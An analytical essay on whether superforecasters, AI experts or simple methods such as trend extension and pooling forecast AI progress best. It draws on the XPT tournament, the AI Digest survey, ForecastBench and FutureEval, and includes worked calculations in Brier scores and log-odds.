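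Extremizing helps because an average is often too cautious. Suppose five people start at 50%, and each has a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone with all five pieces could justify nearly 99%. Real forecasters share much of their evidence, so a smaller adjustment is usually right. If extremizing moves the average from 70% to 84%, and such events happen 84% of the time, the expected Brier score improves by 13%, from 0.154 to 0.134, without any new information.

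The project had also run a prediction market with similar volunteers. It was about 10% more accurate than the analysts' market, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The volunteers' plain average was notably less accurate than the analysts' market. So similar volunteers did worse than the analysts, about as well or much better, depending on how the project combined their forecasts. We don't know how well the analysts would have done with the project's best method, but it would probably have narrowed the gap.

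Two further details favoured the project. Goldstein's team picked the winning method after seeing the results, although several other methods came within 2% of it. The team also averaged Brier scores over the days a question was open. Leech and Yagudin note that this rule isn't proper when a question can close early, because forecasters gain by overstating the chance of an outcome that would close it. Only the volunteers had a reason to adapt to the rule, since the project rewarded many of them under it and the analysts' market used a different one.

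The winning pool mixed regular forecasters with superforecasters. Good Judgment executives Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler confirmed this after a reader challenged Leech and Yagudin's first version on the point. They added that fewer than 20% of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius published his column, so his 30% may have come from earlier data.

They also offered an indirect comparison. The following year, the project ran a market for superforecasters only, and its accuracy didn't differ significantly from that of the winning method. If the two were equally accurate, superforecasters in a market would have beaten analysts in a market by about 35%, and the objection about pooling would no longer apply. But this comparison combines results from two years with different questions, and finding no significant difference doesn't show that two methods are equally accurate.

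It is also unclear how many of the analysts were experts on what they forecast. Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on forecasting in government, noted in a comment on the review that analysts chose their own questions, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been guessing the price of the rouble for fun. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about superforecasters or domain experts, the two groups that matter for AI.

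Secret information does sometimes lead to better forecasts. American intelligence called the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine notable in early December 2021 and later very high, while the Metaculus crowd didn't put it above 50% until mid-February 2022.

Leech and Yagudin still think the best forecasters probably have an advantage of 10% or more over experts with no training in probability, though the one comparison of pooled forecasts they found, on infectious diseases, showed an advantage of only about 3%. They are less sure about machine learning, where they think knowledge of the field might help more, and they suggest recruiting capable practitioners who enjoy forecasting.

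They also make a practical argument for using superforecasters, which holds even if the best experts forecast just as well. Scores make good forecasters easy to find, while publications and job titles don't show who forecasts well. So a policymaker may be choosing between one of the best forecasters and an average expert. This advantage would shrink if AI experts forecast regularly and built up scores.

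### Are experts a biased sample?

People often choose a field because they expect a lot from it, and this can make its members too optimistic even if nobody lies or reasons badly. Suppose the true value of some measure of AI progress in 2035 will be 50, and five students guess 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. Only those who guess above 50 go into AI. The average guess of all five students is correct, but the average among those who enter the field is 65.

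Pooling experts' forecasts can't remove a bias they share. Tschoegl and Armstrong observe that in Tetlock's study, the hedgehogs' average forecast was close to the foxes', presumably because extreme optimists and extreme pessimists balanced each other. That balance may be missing among AI experts, because people who expect little from the technology may never join the field.

Some experts also benefit when AI looks promising. Employees of AI companies may own shares, and academics need grants. Leech and Yagudin give the example of science funders, who may be under pressure to describe the projects they backed too optimistically, while outside forecasters are not.

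The history of AI made this suspicion reasonable. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, thought that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the XPT, recalls in an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten that many superforecasters suspected the progress of 2022 was more of the same hype. Sceptics also remembered that the internet had added less to economic growth than its enthusiasts promised, and presumed that people who predict the biggest effects from a new technology tend to be wrong.

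Experts can reply that some people join a field because they have seen good evidence for it, so their higher forecasts reflect knowledge. Once in the field, they also see results that can correct a mistaken first impression. Todd found that AI experts, too, had expected less progress than occurred, which suggests that they weren't overly optimistic. They may still have had the bias, though, because optimism makes forecasts more accurate when progress is fast.

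Superforecasters may be a biased sample in the opposite direction, if their contests favoured cautious people. Not every expert is an enthusiast, either. David Ferrucci, who had worked in AI for thirty years and led the team behind IBM's quiz-playing system Watson, was cautious when Tetlock and Gardner asked him whether machines could soon match human forecasters. In 2015 they concluded that machines were a long way from doing what superforecasters do. Harford reported that by October 2026 the best specialised AI systems scored 68.8 on ForecastBench, against 68.9 for the typical superforecaster.

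### Teamwork, time and the choice of questions

Good Judgment objects to that near-tie because its superforecasters worked largely alone. It argues more broadly that researchers take away the discussion and revision that produced the superforecasters' record, then present the result as their level of skill. Removing these could make forecasts much less accurate, judging by the gap between lone forecasters and teams in the original tournament. Teams of superforecasters also beat prediction markets by 15% to 30%, according to figures that AI Impacts collected.

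The company also objects to ForecastBench's choice of questions. It considers many of them, such as whether Messi will outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, too easy to settle from existing data. It gets its own topics from people with real decisions to make, and would prefer a continuing contest on questions from such people, with regular updates and public forecasts. Hatch made a related complaint that most of the studies cited in Leech and Yagudin's review didn't include superforecasters.

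The company sells forecasts, so the successes it chooses to report need careful reading. It says that in September 2025 its superforecasters gave a 100% chance of a cut in American interest rates, which then happened, while the market put the chance in the low 90s. Compared with a market forecast of 92%, that improves the Brier score by 0.0064, which is a small gain given the risk of being certain and wrong.

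Its other example is more relevant to AI. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, investors swung towards the view that the Federal Reserve would stop raising rates. The superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. Good Judgment credits their discipline in not overreacting to dramatic news. But the same discipline may have hurt superforecasters on MATH in 2022, when they raised their forecasts too little after the news of Minerva. To know when to hold a forecast steady, forecasters have to tell a passing shock from a lasting change, and in AI that may take technical knowledge.

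The complaint about teamwork is fair for surveys that collect individual answers, but it applies less to the XPT, where participants had months to discuss and revise their forecasts. McCluskey still thought the organisers spread the discussion over too many questions (59), and would have preferred to concentrate on a few central disagreements. More time on each question might have helped the superforecasters, but it might also have helped the experts, since most of them had less practice at forecasting.

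Experts can make the same complaint about the study that damaged their reputation, because Tetlock's political specialists forecast alone. Tetlock and Gardner later called this "hardly the ideal forecasting method".

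## The case that method matters more than who forecasts

Some people think that whether forecasters extend a measured trend and pool their answers matters more than whether they are experts or superforecasters. An expert and a superforecaster who fit the same line to the same scores will make the same prediction, whatever else they know. Some of the evidence so far fits this view. On MATH, Steinhardt's adjusted trend did as well as an hour of technical analysis, and in the XPT, pooling made over five times as much difference as group membership.

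### Extending a benchmark trend

The simplest way to extend a trend is to add the same number of points each year. This works badly for most benchmarks, because scores can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. Suppose a benchmark has a few easy tasks, a few very hard ones and many in between. A weak system that improves a little will solve only a few more tasks, while a middling system that improves by the same amount will solve many more. Scores therefore rise slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top.

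When progress is measured in odds, a gain of two percentage points near the bottom of the scale can signal almost as much progress as a gain of ten points higher up. A system that scores 2% solves one task for every 49 it fails, and at 4% it solves one for every 24, which multiplies its odds of success by 2.04. Rising from 10% to 20% takes it from one for every 9 to one for every 4, which multiplies the odds by 2.25.

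The log-odds of a score p are ln(p/(1 − p)). If the odds are multiplied by the same factor each year, the log-odds rise by a constant amount, so the S-shaped curve of scores becomes a straight line. If the best score was 10% last year and is 20% now, the log-odds rose by 0.81, from −2.20 to −1.39. Another rise of 0.81 gives −0.58, which the formula 1/(1 + e^−x) converts back to a score of 36%. The table compares this projection with two cruder ones.

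| Years from now | Add 10 points a year | Double every year | Equal steps in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 40% | 36% |
| 2 | 40% | 80% | 56% |
| 3 | 50% | 160% | 74% |

A forecaster can fit a trend to benchmark scores without knowing how the systems work, but it helps to know which scores to trust. Low scores are noisy. On a benchmark of 300 problems, 2% means six right answers, and two more from lucky guesses would raise the odds of a right answer by a third. Different testers may also get different scores for the same model. OpenAI measured about 25% for its model o3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured 18.7%. A forecaster who mixes the two sources will get the slope of the trend wrong.

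### What 421 people expected of 2025

AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, recruited 421 people, mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. A few had strong forecasting records, but as a group they were neither superforecasters nor senior experts.

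Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
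| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

For a mostly junior group, these are good forecasts. The misses on OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified are almost equal in log-odds, at 0.57 and 0.55, although the OSWorld miss is much larger in percentage points. On SWE-bench, the forecast score of 88% meant failing 12% of tasks, while the actual score of 80.9% meant failing 19%, which is a large difference. The SWE-bench forecast was also very demanding, because a single system would have had to solve more problems than all the models Epoch had tested, which together solved 87%.

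The largest error, on Cybench, was 1.03 in log-odds. Epoch identified two likely causes from the explanations a few dozen people gave for their forecasts. Some respondents discussed how hard the tasks were and didn't extrapolate from past scores. Many also expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking. Both arguments sound like knowledge of the field, but they led people away from the trend.

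On RE-Bench, forecasters who predicted scores between 0.9 and 1.2 tended to rely more on past rates of improvement, and the actual score fell in that range. Those who predicted higher scores argued that companies would work hard on such tasks. Some went above 1.82, the highest average score the tasks allow. But few forecasters gave reasons, and those who extended the trend used different data and got different answers.

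The FrontierMath median was probably accurate overall in part because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. o3's result came out while the survey was open and raised the record from 2% to about 24%. The median was about 30% too low before that and about 10% too high afterwards. Epoch's own writer did worse. Knowing that roughly a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, the writer thought 75% was a reasonable forecast. But the levels turned out to be a poor guide to what AI could solve, partly because a system can sometimes guess an answer without a full proof.

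The respondents' wider beliefs about AI made little difference to their accuracy. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected them later. The second group scored slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). This supports the third view, but only among AI enthusiasts, and the survey had no separate panel of superforecasters.

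### When growth speeds up

Survey respondents also forecast the combined annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the true figure was $30.4 billion.

Some of the error came from an outdated baseline. The survey's figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents said they expected revenue to grow two- or threefold, as it had before. Threefold growth from the corrected baseline gives $19.2 billion, which is still far too low because revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

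The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's starting figure. The same growth from the correct base would have led to $21.8 billion. In proportional terms, the old figure accounts for about half of the shortfall and unexpectedly fast growth for the other half. A better briefing would have fixed the starting figure. Trend extension is still prone to the growth error because it assumes that growth will continue at its past rate. That error also compounds, since two years of threefold growth multiply revenue by 9, while two years of 4.8-fold growth multiply it by 23.

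Other people who extended AI trends have had the same trouble. In March 2025 Todd published figures for what a "continuation of trend" would mean by the end of 2026, and they underestimated progress. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a mid-January 2026 forecast of the length of software tasks that AI could complete half the time. By early March the forecast already looked clearly too conservative.

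Someone has to judge whether the old rate will hold, and knowledge of the field may help with that. Most of the respondents here worked in or studied AI, but their knowledge didn't help enough. They were also too sure of their revenue forecasts. Only 58% of the ranges they thought 80% likely to contain the revenue figure did so, compared with 70% to 87% on the five benchmarks.

Not all of the forecasters' errors were underestimates. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Epoch suggests that forecasts of AI's effects on the world were worse partly because good data to extrapolate from was scarcer. If so, collecting more data on revenue and adoption might improve forecasts more than changing who makes them.

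### What pooling can repair

How much pooling helps depends on how much of the error people share. Suppose everyone's forecast has the same bias b, plus a personal error of typical size σ that is independent of everyone else's. The expected squared error of the average of N forecasts is then

b² + σ²/N

If b is 10 points and σ is 15, one person typically misses by 18 points, the average of ten people by 11, and the average of a hundred by 10.1. Averaging ten people gives most of the benefit, and adding more can't bring the error below 10. The median of the 317 answers to the revenue question was still too low by almost half.

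Shared errors cause the same problem when experts and superforecasters combine their probabilities. Suppose superforecasters give some AI advance a 2% chance and experts give it 9%. The plain average is 5.5%. Averaging the log-odds, which accounts for the proportional difference between the two forecasts, gives 4.3% (the log-odds are −3.89 and −2.31, and their average is −3.10).

If the advance happens, the log scores are −3.91 for the superforecasters, −2.41 for the experts and −3.15 for the pool. The pool scores slightly better than the average of the two groups' scores, and this method never scores worse than that average, which helps a policymaker who doesn't know which group to trust. But both groups thought the advance unlikely, at 2% and 9%, and averaging their forecasts can't produce a probability above 9%.

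Extremizing, which helped the Good Judgment Project, would make the pooled forecast worse here. Doubling the pool's log-odds would lower its probability from 4.3% to 0.2% and its log score to −6.2. Experts and superforecasters may doubt an advance for the same reason, in which case their agreement doesn't justify a more extreme forecast.

Open Philanthropy (2023), a funder of AI safety work, cites an analysis from that year in which Metaculus's pooled forecasts were less accurate, by Brier score, on some AI questions than on the site's questions as a whole. An earlier analysis of 64 AI questions had found weak, inconclusive signs that the site's forecasts were biased towards faster progress, so a crowd's shared error isn't necessarily towards caution.

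### Forecasting by machine

AI forecasting systems are a useful test of the third view because their builders have to turn a method into a program. One of the best, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several language models and uses another model to produce the final answer. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a similar system, concluded that combining several runs "is not optional".

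Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) argues that judgment matters less in forecasting than its author used to think. People often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long, whereas an AI system can look up base rates for almost every part of a question. The author works with Preseen, which builds such systems, and so has an interest in this conclusion.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) says that people who extend trend lines had long predicted that AI would beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. Trend extension seems to have got this AI forecast about right.

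"Indistinguishable" here means only that the data couldn't rule out equal accuracy. The tests gave p = 0.41 for Cassi and about 0.15 for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The human forecasts dated from July 2024, so the institute had to adjust statistically for the different questions that people and machines had answered.

Good Judgment also raised the problem that forecasters can copy market prices. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and forecasters can see the current market price or crowd forecast. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with the prices they had been shown. After correction for multiple testing, 442 did significantly worse than the price and none did significantly better. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating it.

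ForecastBench ran its own basic models with and without the market price. On an index where higher is better, they scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price as the forecast would have scored 70.9, while the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, scored 75.6 and Cassi scored 76.6. A market price is a kind of pooled forecast, so these figures are good evidence for pooling but weaker evidence that AI systems can forecast well on their own.

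Metaculus runs a more recent comparison, FutureEval, which hides the human forecasts from the AI systems. Its human team consists of ten Pros, forecasters with strong records on the site. In the second quarter of 2025, they beat a team of the best AI systems by 20 points per question. By spring 2026 the lead was 1.25 points, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) put it at 0.26 in December, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). But four of the ten Pros still beat every individual AI system.

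FutureEval also shows that the choice of forecasters still matters when forecasts are pooled. Adding a few strong forecasters helped, but adding many weak ones made the pool worse. In the summer round, a team of the ten best AI systems nearly matched the Pros, while a team of all 274 systems finished 12 points behind them. In the spring round, Metaculus found that the best system alone trailed the Pros by 4.5 points and that teams of two to ten trailed by about 2.

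It is hard to say how much of the machines' success comes from method. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems. If that is right, the method built around a model improves its forecasts about as much as six months of progress in the model itself. The models also contain far more factual knowledge than any one person, so their success could support the case for knowledge as well as for method.

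### Do AI systems forecast AI well?

None of these results shows how accurate the systems are on AI questions. ForecastBench's automatically generated questions come from data on armed conflict, economics, share prices and Wikipedia. Metaculus includes AI among its 17 categories, but its analyses don't score AI separately. In the spring round, the Pros and machines forecast on the same 99 questions, so about six would have been on AI if the questions were split evenly across categories.

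Accuracy on other subjects may not carry over to AI questions. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that language models' forecasting accuracy varies with the subject, and that adding news improves their forecasts in some fields and worsens them in others. The models sometimes gave too much weight to rumours or recent events, which could be a serious weakness on AI questions. Many AI questions also ask for a number, while the tests in *AIA Forecaster* covered only yes-or-no questions. In FutureEval's spring 2026 results, the AI team beat the Pros on numerical questions, but there were only 21 such questions.

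*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) comes closer to the right test. The researchers asked leading models to predict future scores on several AI benchmarks. Their predictions for Humanity's Last Exam varied widely, especially for systems allowed to use tools. But the study has no actual scores to compare the predictions with.

The limited evidence looks bad for AI forecasters. Alexander says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a few famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI did solve one. A single miss at 5% proves little, but Alexander sees it as part of a pattern of underestimates. Some experts don't think there is anything to explain. Nobody in this dispute has offered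 a scored comparison of AI systems with human experts on a large set of AI questions.

One possible cause is that the machines have copied human habits. In the standard prompt for its own AI forecasters, Metaculus tells them to give extra weight to the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is sensible advice for most subjects, but it could easily make forecasts of AI progress too low. Those systems didn't reach the top ten in spring 2026, and the best ones may use different instructions. Still, if people and machines share this habit, pooling their forecasts won't correct it. Metaculus could test whether the instruction lowers forecasts by running the same model on the same AI questions with and without it.

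## The 2022 tournament: what the resolved questions show

Superforecasters and human experts forecast the same AI results in the XPT in 2022. Several of those results were known by mid-2025, and the two groups' forecasts on AI questions have been scored and compared. The AI experts had given each of the four main results a higher probability than the superforecasters had. Yet across all the subjects in the tournament, the two groups were about equally accurate.

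### Who took part and how

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, swaps these two numbers, which must be an error because 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI risk.

The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other subjects, or on existential risk in general. According to the full study, as quoted by readers in comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, two analysts sorted applicants by their publications and work history, and a third person settled disagreements. Someone counted as a domain expert only on questions in their own field, so an AI researcher was one on benchmark scores but not on bioweapons.

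Participants first made their forecasts alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate online teams, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. In later stages the two groups argued with each other, and each team wrote up the main reasons behind its members' forecasts. People typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions due in 2024 and 2030. Questions running to 2100 would resolve too late for such prizes, so for the long-run questions the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", which pays forecasters for predicting what other participants will say. This gives people a reason to think carefully, but it rewards knowledge of the consensus. If the other participants' median is 2%, someone who predicts 2% wins the money whether the true risk is 0.1% or 20%. The organisers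 also offered prizes for good written arguments.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the tournament was meant to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' judgment to produce good forecasts that both groups accepted. This plan mostly failed. For one question, participants predicted when a single AI system would first pass four tests, including convincing a determined questioner in a two-hour conversation that it was human. During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' answers shrank by 38%, while that of the AI experts' answers grew by 35%.

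The superforecasters' remaining caution about MATH in October may be due as much to the tournament's slow comment threads as to the difficulty of passing on technical judgment. One participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning, and that their dozen teammates were mostly anonymous usernames. Another kept wanting to set up calls to discuss disagreements. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

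Few AI experts answered any one AI question. Hadshar reports nine for the question about the four tests and five for one about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that human-level AI exists, while 27 to 34 superforecasters answered these questions. Medians from so few experts are imprecise. If five experts are a random sample of their field, an interval with a 94% chance of containing the field's true median must run from their lowest answer to their highest. With 34 forecasters, an interval with the same chance runs only from the 12th-lowest answer to the 23rd. The benchmark questions may have attracted more experts, but the tournament had only about 30 AI experts in total.

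They weren't a random sample either. About 42% of all the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Attendees may have followed AI more closely than the average researcher, or expected more progress.

### Four AI results

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known outcomes. Those 38 covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. There are many more questions than the 59 topics participants discussed, presumably because each forecast date counts as a separate question.

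The Forecasting Research Institute highlights four AI results. Three are scores on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of answering questions about long passages of text). The fourth is the gold-medal performance that AI systems achieved in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The table shows the probability each group gave to each result.

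| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The experts came closest on QuALITY, but even there they gave the result slightly less than a 50% chance. They gave the Olympiad result, which also happened, only an 8.6% chance. That was a bad forecast, though much better than the superforecasters' 2.3%.

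The benchmark probabilities need some care because they were converted from the percentiles forecasters gave for the score. On MATH, the experts' 95th percentile was a score of 95%, and the best actual score at the start of 2025 was 94.8%. That percentile implies only about a 5% chance of a score as high as the actual one, well below the 21.4% in the table.

One possible explanation is that the institute averaged the individual probabilities, while the 95th percentile was a median across experts. A few very high forecasts can raise an average substantially. If one expert in five had said 90% and the rest 4%, the average would be about 21%. The question may instead have closed before the last improvements, when the record was lower. Either way, the table is better evidence of which group was closer than of how close each group was.

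### How strongly the results favour the experts

One way to weigh the evidence is to ask how probable each group's forecasts made the whole set of results, and divide one answer by the other. If the four results were independent, the probabilities multiply. The superforecasters' forecasts then gave the set a probability of 0.003%, or about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' gave it 0.2%, or 1 in 500. The ratio is

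2.30 × 3.47 × 2.16 × 3.74 ≈ 65

On this reading, the results favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1.

But the four results weren't independent. Better language models raised the scores on all three benchmarks at once, and two of the four results concern mathematics. At the other extreme, suppose an Olympiad gold by 2025 would always have come with the high benchmark scores. The probability of all four results is then the probability of the gold, the least likely of them, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts, and the ratio falls to 3.7. Dividing the groups' average probabilities gives 2.5. On this assumption, the evidence favours the experts by roughly 3 to 1.

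The right ratio lies somewhere between 3 and 65. GPT-4 had set a new record on MMLU by the spring of 2023, while the Olympiad gold took two more years and much stronger mathematical reasoning, so a forecaster could reasonably have expected the first without the second. If the three benchmarks count as one surprise, with a typical ratio of 2.6, and the Olympiad counts as another, the combined ratio is about 10 to 1. This estimate is rough, but it is easier to defend than either extreme.

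A ratio of 10 to 1 should change most people's views considerably. Someone who first thought either group equally likely to give the better probabilities on AI would now be about 91% confident that the experts' were better. Someone who first favoured the superforecasters 4 to 1 would now favour the experts 2.5 to 1.

Nobody asked either group for the probability of all four results together, so all these ratios assume that both groups thought the results equally closely linked. If the superforecasters had treated the results as fully linked and the experts had treated them as independent, the joint probabilities would be 2.3% for the superforecasters and 0.2% for the experts, and the evidence would favour the superforecasters by about 11 to 1. There is no particular reason to think the groups differed in this way, but the example shows how much the ratios depend on the assumption.

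The ratio also compares only these two sets of forecasts, so the experts could have beaten the superforecasters and still misjudged AI quite badly. If the four results were independent, a naive enthusiast who gave each one a 50% chance would have given the whole set 31 times the probability that the experts did.

It is harder to say whether the experts would win again on new AI questions. If the groups were equally good and the questions independent, one group or the other would win all four by luck 12.5% of the time. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so even four wins out of four aren't statistically significant, and winning all four by luck is more likely if the questions' outcomes are correlated. This calculation ignores how large the gaps were. It is consistent with the 65-to-1 figure, which measures how well two particular sets of forecasts fitted what happened, not whether one group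 has a general advantage.

### Why the groups tied overall

Across the 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields had nearly identical accuracy. The gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups was not statistically significant. The overall score is a poor test of whether AI experts had an advantage on AI questions, because most of the questions were about other topics.

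If the experts were half a standard deviation more accurate on the four AI results and level on the other 34 questions, their lead over the whole set would be 0.5 × 4/38, or 0.05 standard deviations. For those four questions alone to produce a lead of 0.18, the experts would have to be 1.7 standard deviations better on each. The resolved questions also included other indicators of AI progress, so AI's real share is larger than four in 38. But even if it were twice as large, being half a standard deviation better on AI would add only about 0.11 to the overall lead.

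Many of the other questions also did little to separate the groups, because they asked about unlikely events that, as expected, didn't happen. If one group says 1%, the other says 3%, and the event doesn't happen, their Brier scores differ by 0.0008. On the Olympiad question, forecasts of 2.3% and 8.6% produced Brier scores of 0.955 and 0.835, a difference of 0.12, about 150 times as large. The more questions a tournament has about unlikely events that don't happen, the closer the groups' average scores will be.

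The experts did worse than the superforecasters on some other subjects, notably climate technology, where they overestimated progress by more. So the overall tie probably combines an expert lead on AI with small differences or expert losses on other subjects. The institute's significance test covers all the subjects together, so it can't confirm or rule out a lead on AI. The tie is still a respectable result for the experts, who weren't selected for forecasting skill.

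### The public and two simple rules

The institute also scored a sample of educated members of the public on these questions. They finished 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is the difference between the 50th and the 3rd percentile and ten times the largest gap between groups in the tournament.

The comparison can't show why the participants did so well, though. They knew more or had more practice, but they also had months to think, other people's arguments to read and money to win. One reader of the announcement suggested recruiting a third group, such as university staff who work on unrelated subjects, and giving them the same task and amount of time. That would show how much of the gap comes from effort.

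Individual forecasters, whether superforecasters or experts, failed to beat either of two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The participants' pooled median was more accurate than a typical individual by about one standard deviation, which would put it ahead of roughly 84% of individuals if accuracy follows a bell curve. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, and none that it beat the trend algorithm.

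This is good evidence that method matters more than who forecasts, at least on the tournament's questions as a whole. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the algorithms' success partly to the questions, many of which concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. A rule that predicts no change will rarely be far wrong on such questions.

A rule of "no change" can be very wrong on AI questions. Minerva scored 50.3% on MATH in the summer of 2022, and the record at the start of 2025 was 94.8%, so the rule would have missed by more than 44 points. The experts' median forecast of 80% missed by about 15. The finding that individuals couldn't beat the no-change rule therefore shouldn't be applied to AI, where both experts and superforecasters could easily beat it.

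On MATH, the trend rule would have given one of the worst forecasts or one of the best, depending on whether someone applied it in early June 2022 or a few weeks later. In early June, the record had been stuck at about 7% for well over a year, so the forecast would have been about 7%. In July, with Minerva included, Steinhardt's estimate of 2.9 points a month would have taken the score to 100% by the end of 2023. Capped at 100%, that forecast would have been only 5 points too high at the start of 2025. Using the rule well required noticing that the trend had changed, and the experts seem to have noticed sooner.

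### From benchmark scores to extinction

The organisers hoped that short-run accuracy would help settle the disagreement about long-run risk. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. If the people who made accurate forecasts for 2024 had also tended to agree with one group about extinction risk, that group's estimate would deserve more trust.

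The institute correlated participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various long-run risks, and every correlation was close to zero. The most and least accurate quarters of participants did not differ consistently in their views of these risks.

This null result is weak evidence about whether the people who forecast AI well were more worried about AI. The accuracy scores came from all 38 questions, so they mostly measured how well people forecast energy, weapons and disease. A person could have been right about every AI benchmark and still have had an average score.

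Luck also adds noise to the accuracy scores, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. If half of the variation in measured accuracy were luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as only 0.14. With 169 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant, and dropouts raise that threshold. The data can rule out a strong link between accuracy and beliefs about risk, but a modest one could easily have gone undetected.

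A deeper problem is that worried and unworried participants often made the same short-run forecasts. Karger and colleagues found that the people most concerned about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. A reader of the announcement quoted a similar finding from the full study, that the most and least worried participants agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-run indicators. When two people give the same probability for an event in 2024, the outcome can't show which of them is right about 2100, and resolving more such questions doesn't help.

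The two groups did differ on the AI benchmarks, however. Even if those results led someone to trust the experts much more than the superforecasters, their combined estimate would rise only from 1.7% to somewhere under 3%. Weighting the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% equally gives 1.7%. Weighting the experts 3 to 1 gives 2.3%, and 10 to 1 gives 2.8%.

That calculation also makes the big assumption that whoever forecasts benchmarks better will forecast extinction better. For AI to cause extinction, systems have to become very capable, people have to lose control of them or misuse them, and everyone has to die as a result. The MATH and Olympiad results bear on how fast systems become capable. A superforecaster could accept that they had underestimated AI progress and still think humanity would very probably survive powerful AI. They should raise their estimate of extinction risk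 somewhat, because dangerous systems may arrive sooner, but they needn't move all the way to 3%.

Some evidence from the tournament points the other way. Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, and the strongest proponents of AI risk overestimated how worried the others were. The organisers were testing whether this skill might be an early sign of accuracy on questions that won't resolve for decades. On AI, though, the tournament's consensus was too cautious about all four results, so predicting other people's forecasts was a different skill from predicting AI progress.

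The long-run forecasts themselves are also open to doubt. After the tournament, the organisers asked for the chance that AI would be "transformative" by 2070, which they defined as the world economy growing by more than 15% in a single year. The median answer was 15% among 23 AI experts and 3.8% among 78 superforecasters. In the same survey, they asked for the chance of growth that fast by 2100, without using the word "transformative". The medians were 5% for the experts and 3% for the superforecasters. Growth that fast by 2070 would also count as growth by 2100, so the second probability can't be lower than the first. If every respondent had been consistent, the second median would have been at least as high as the first. Both groups were inconsistent, the experts by much more, apparently because the word "transformative" brought AI to mind.

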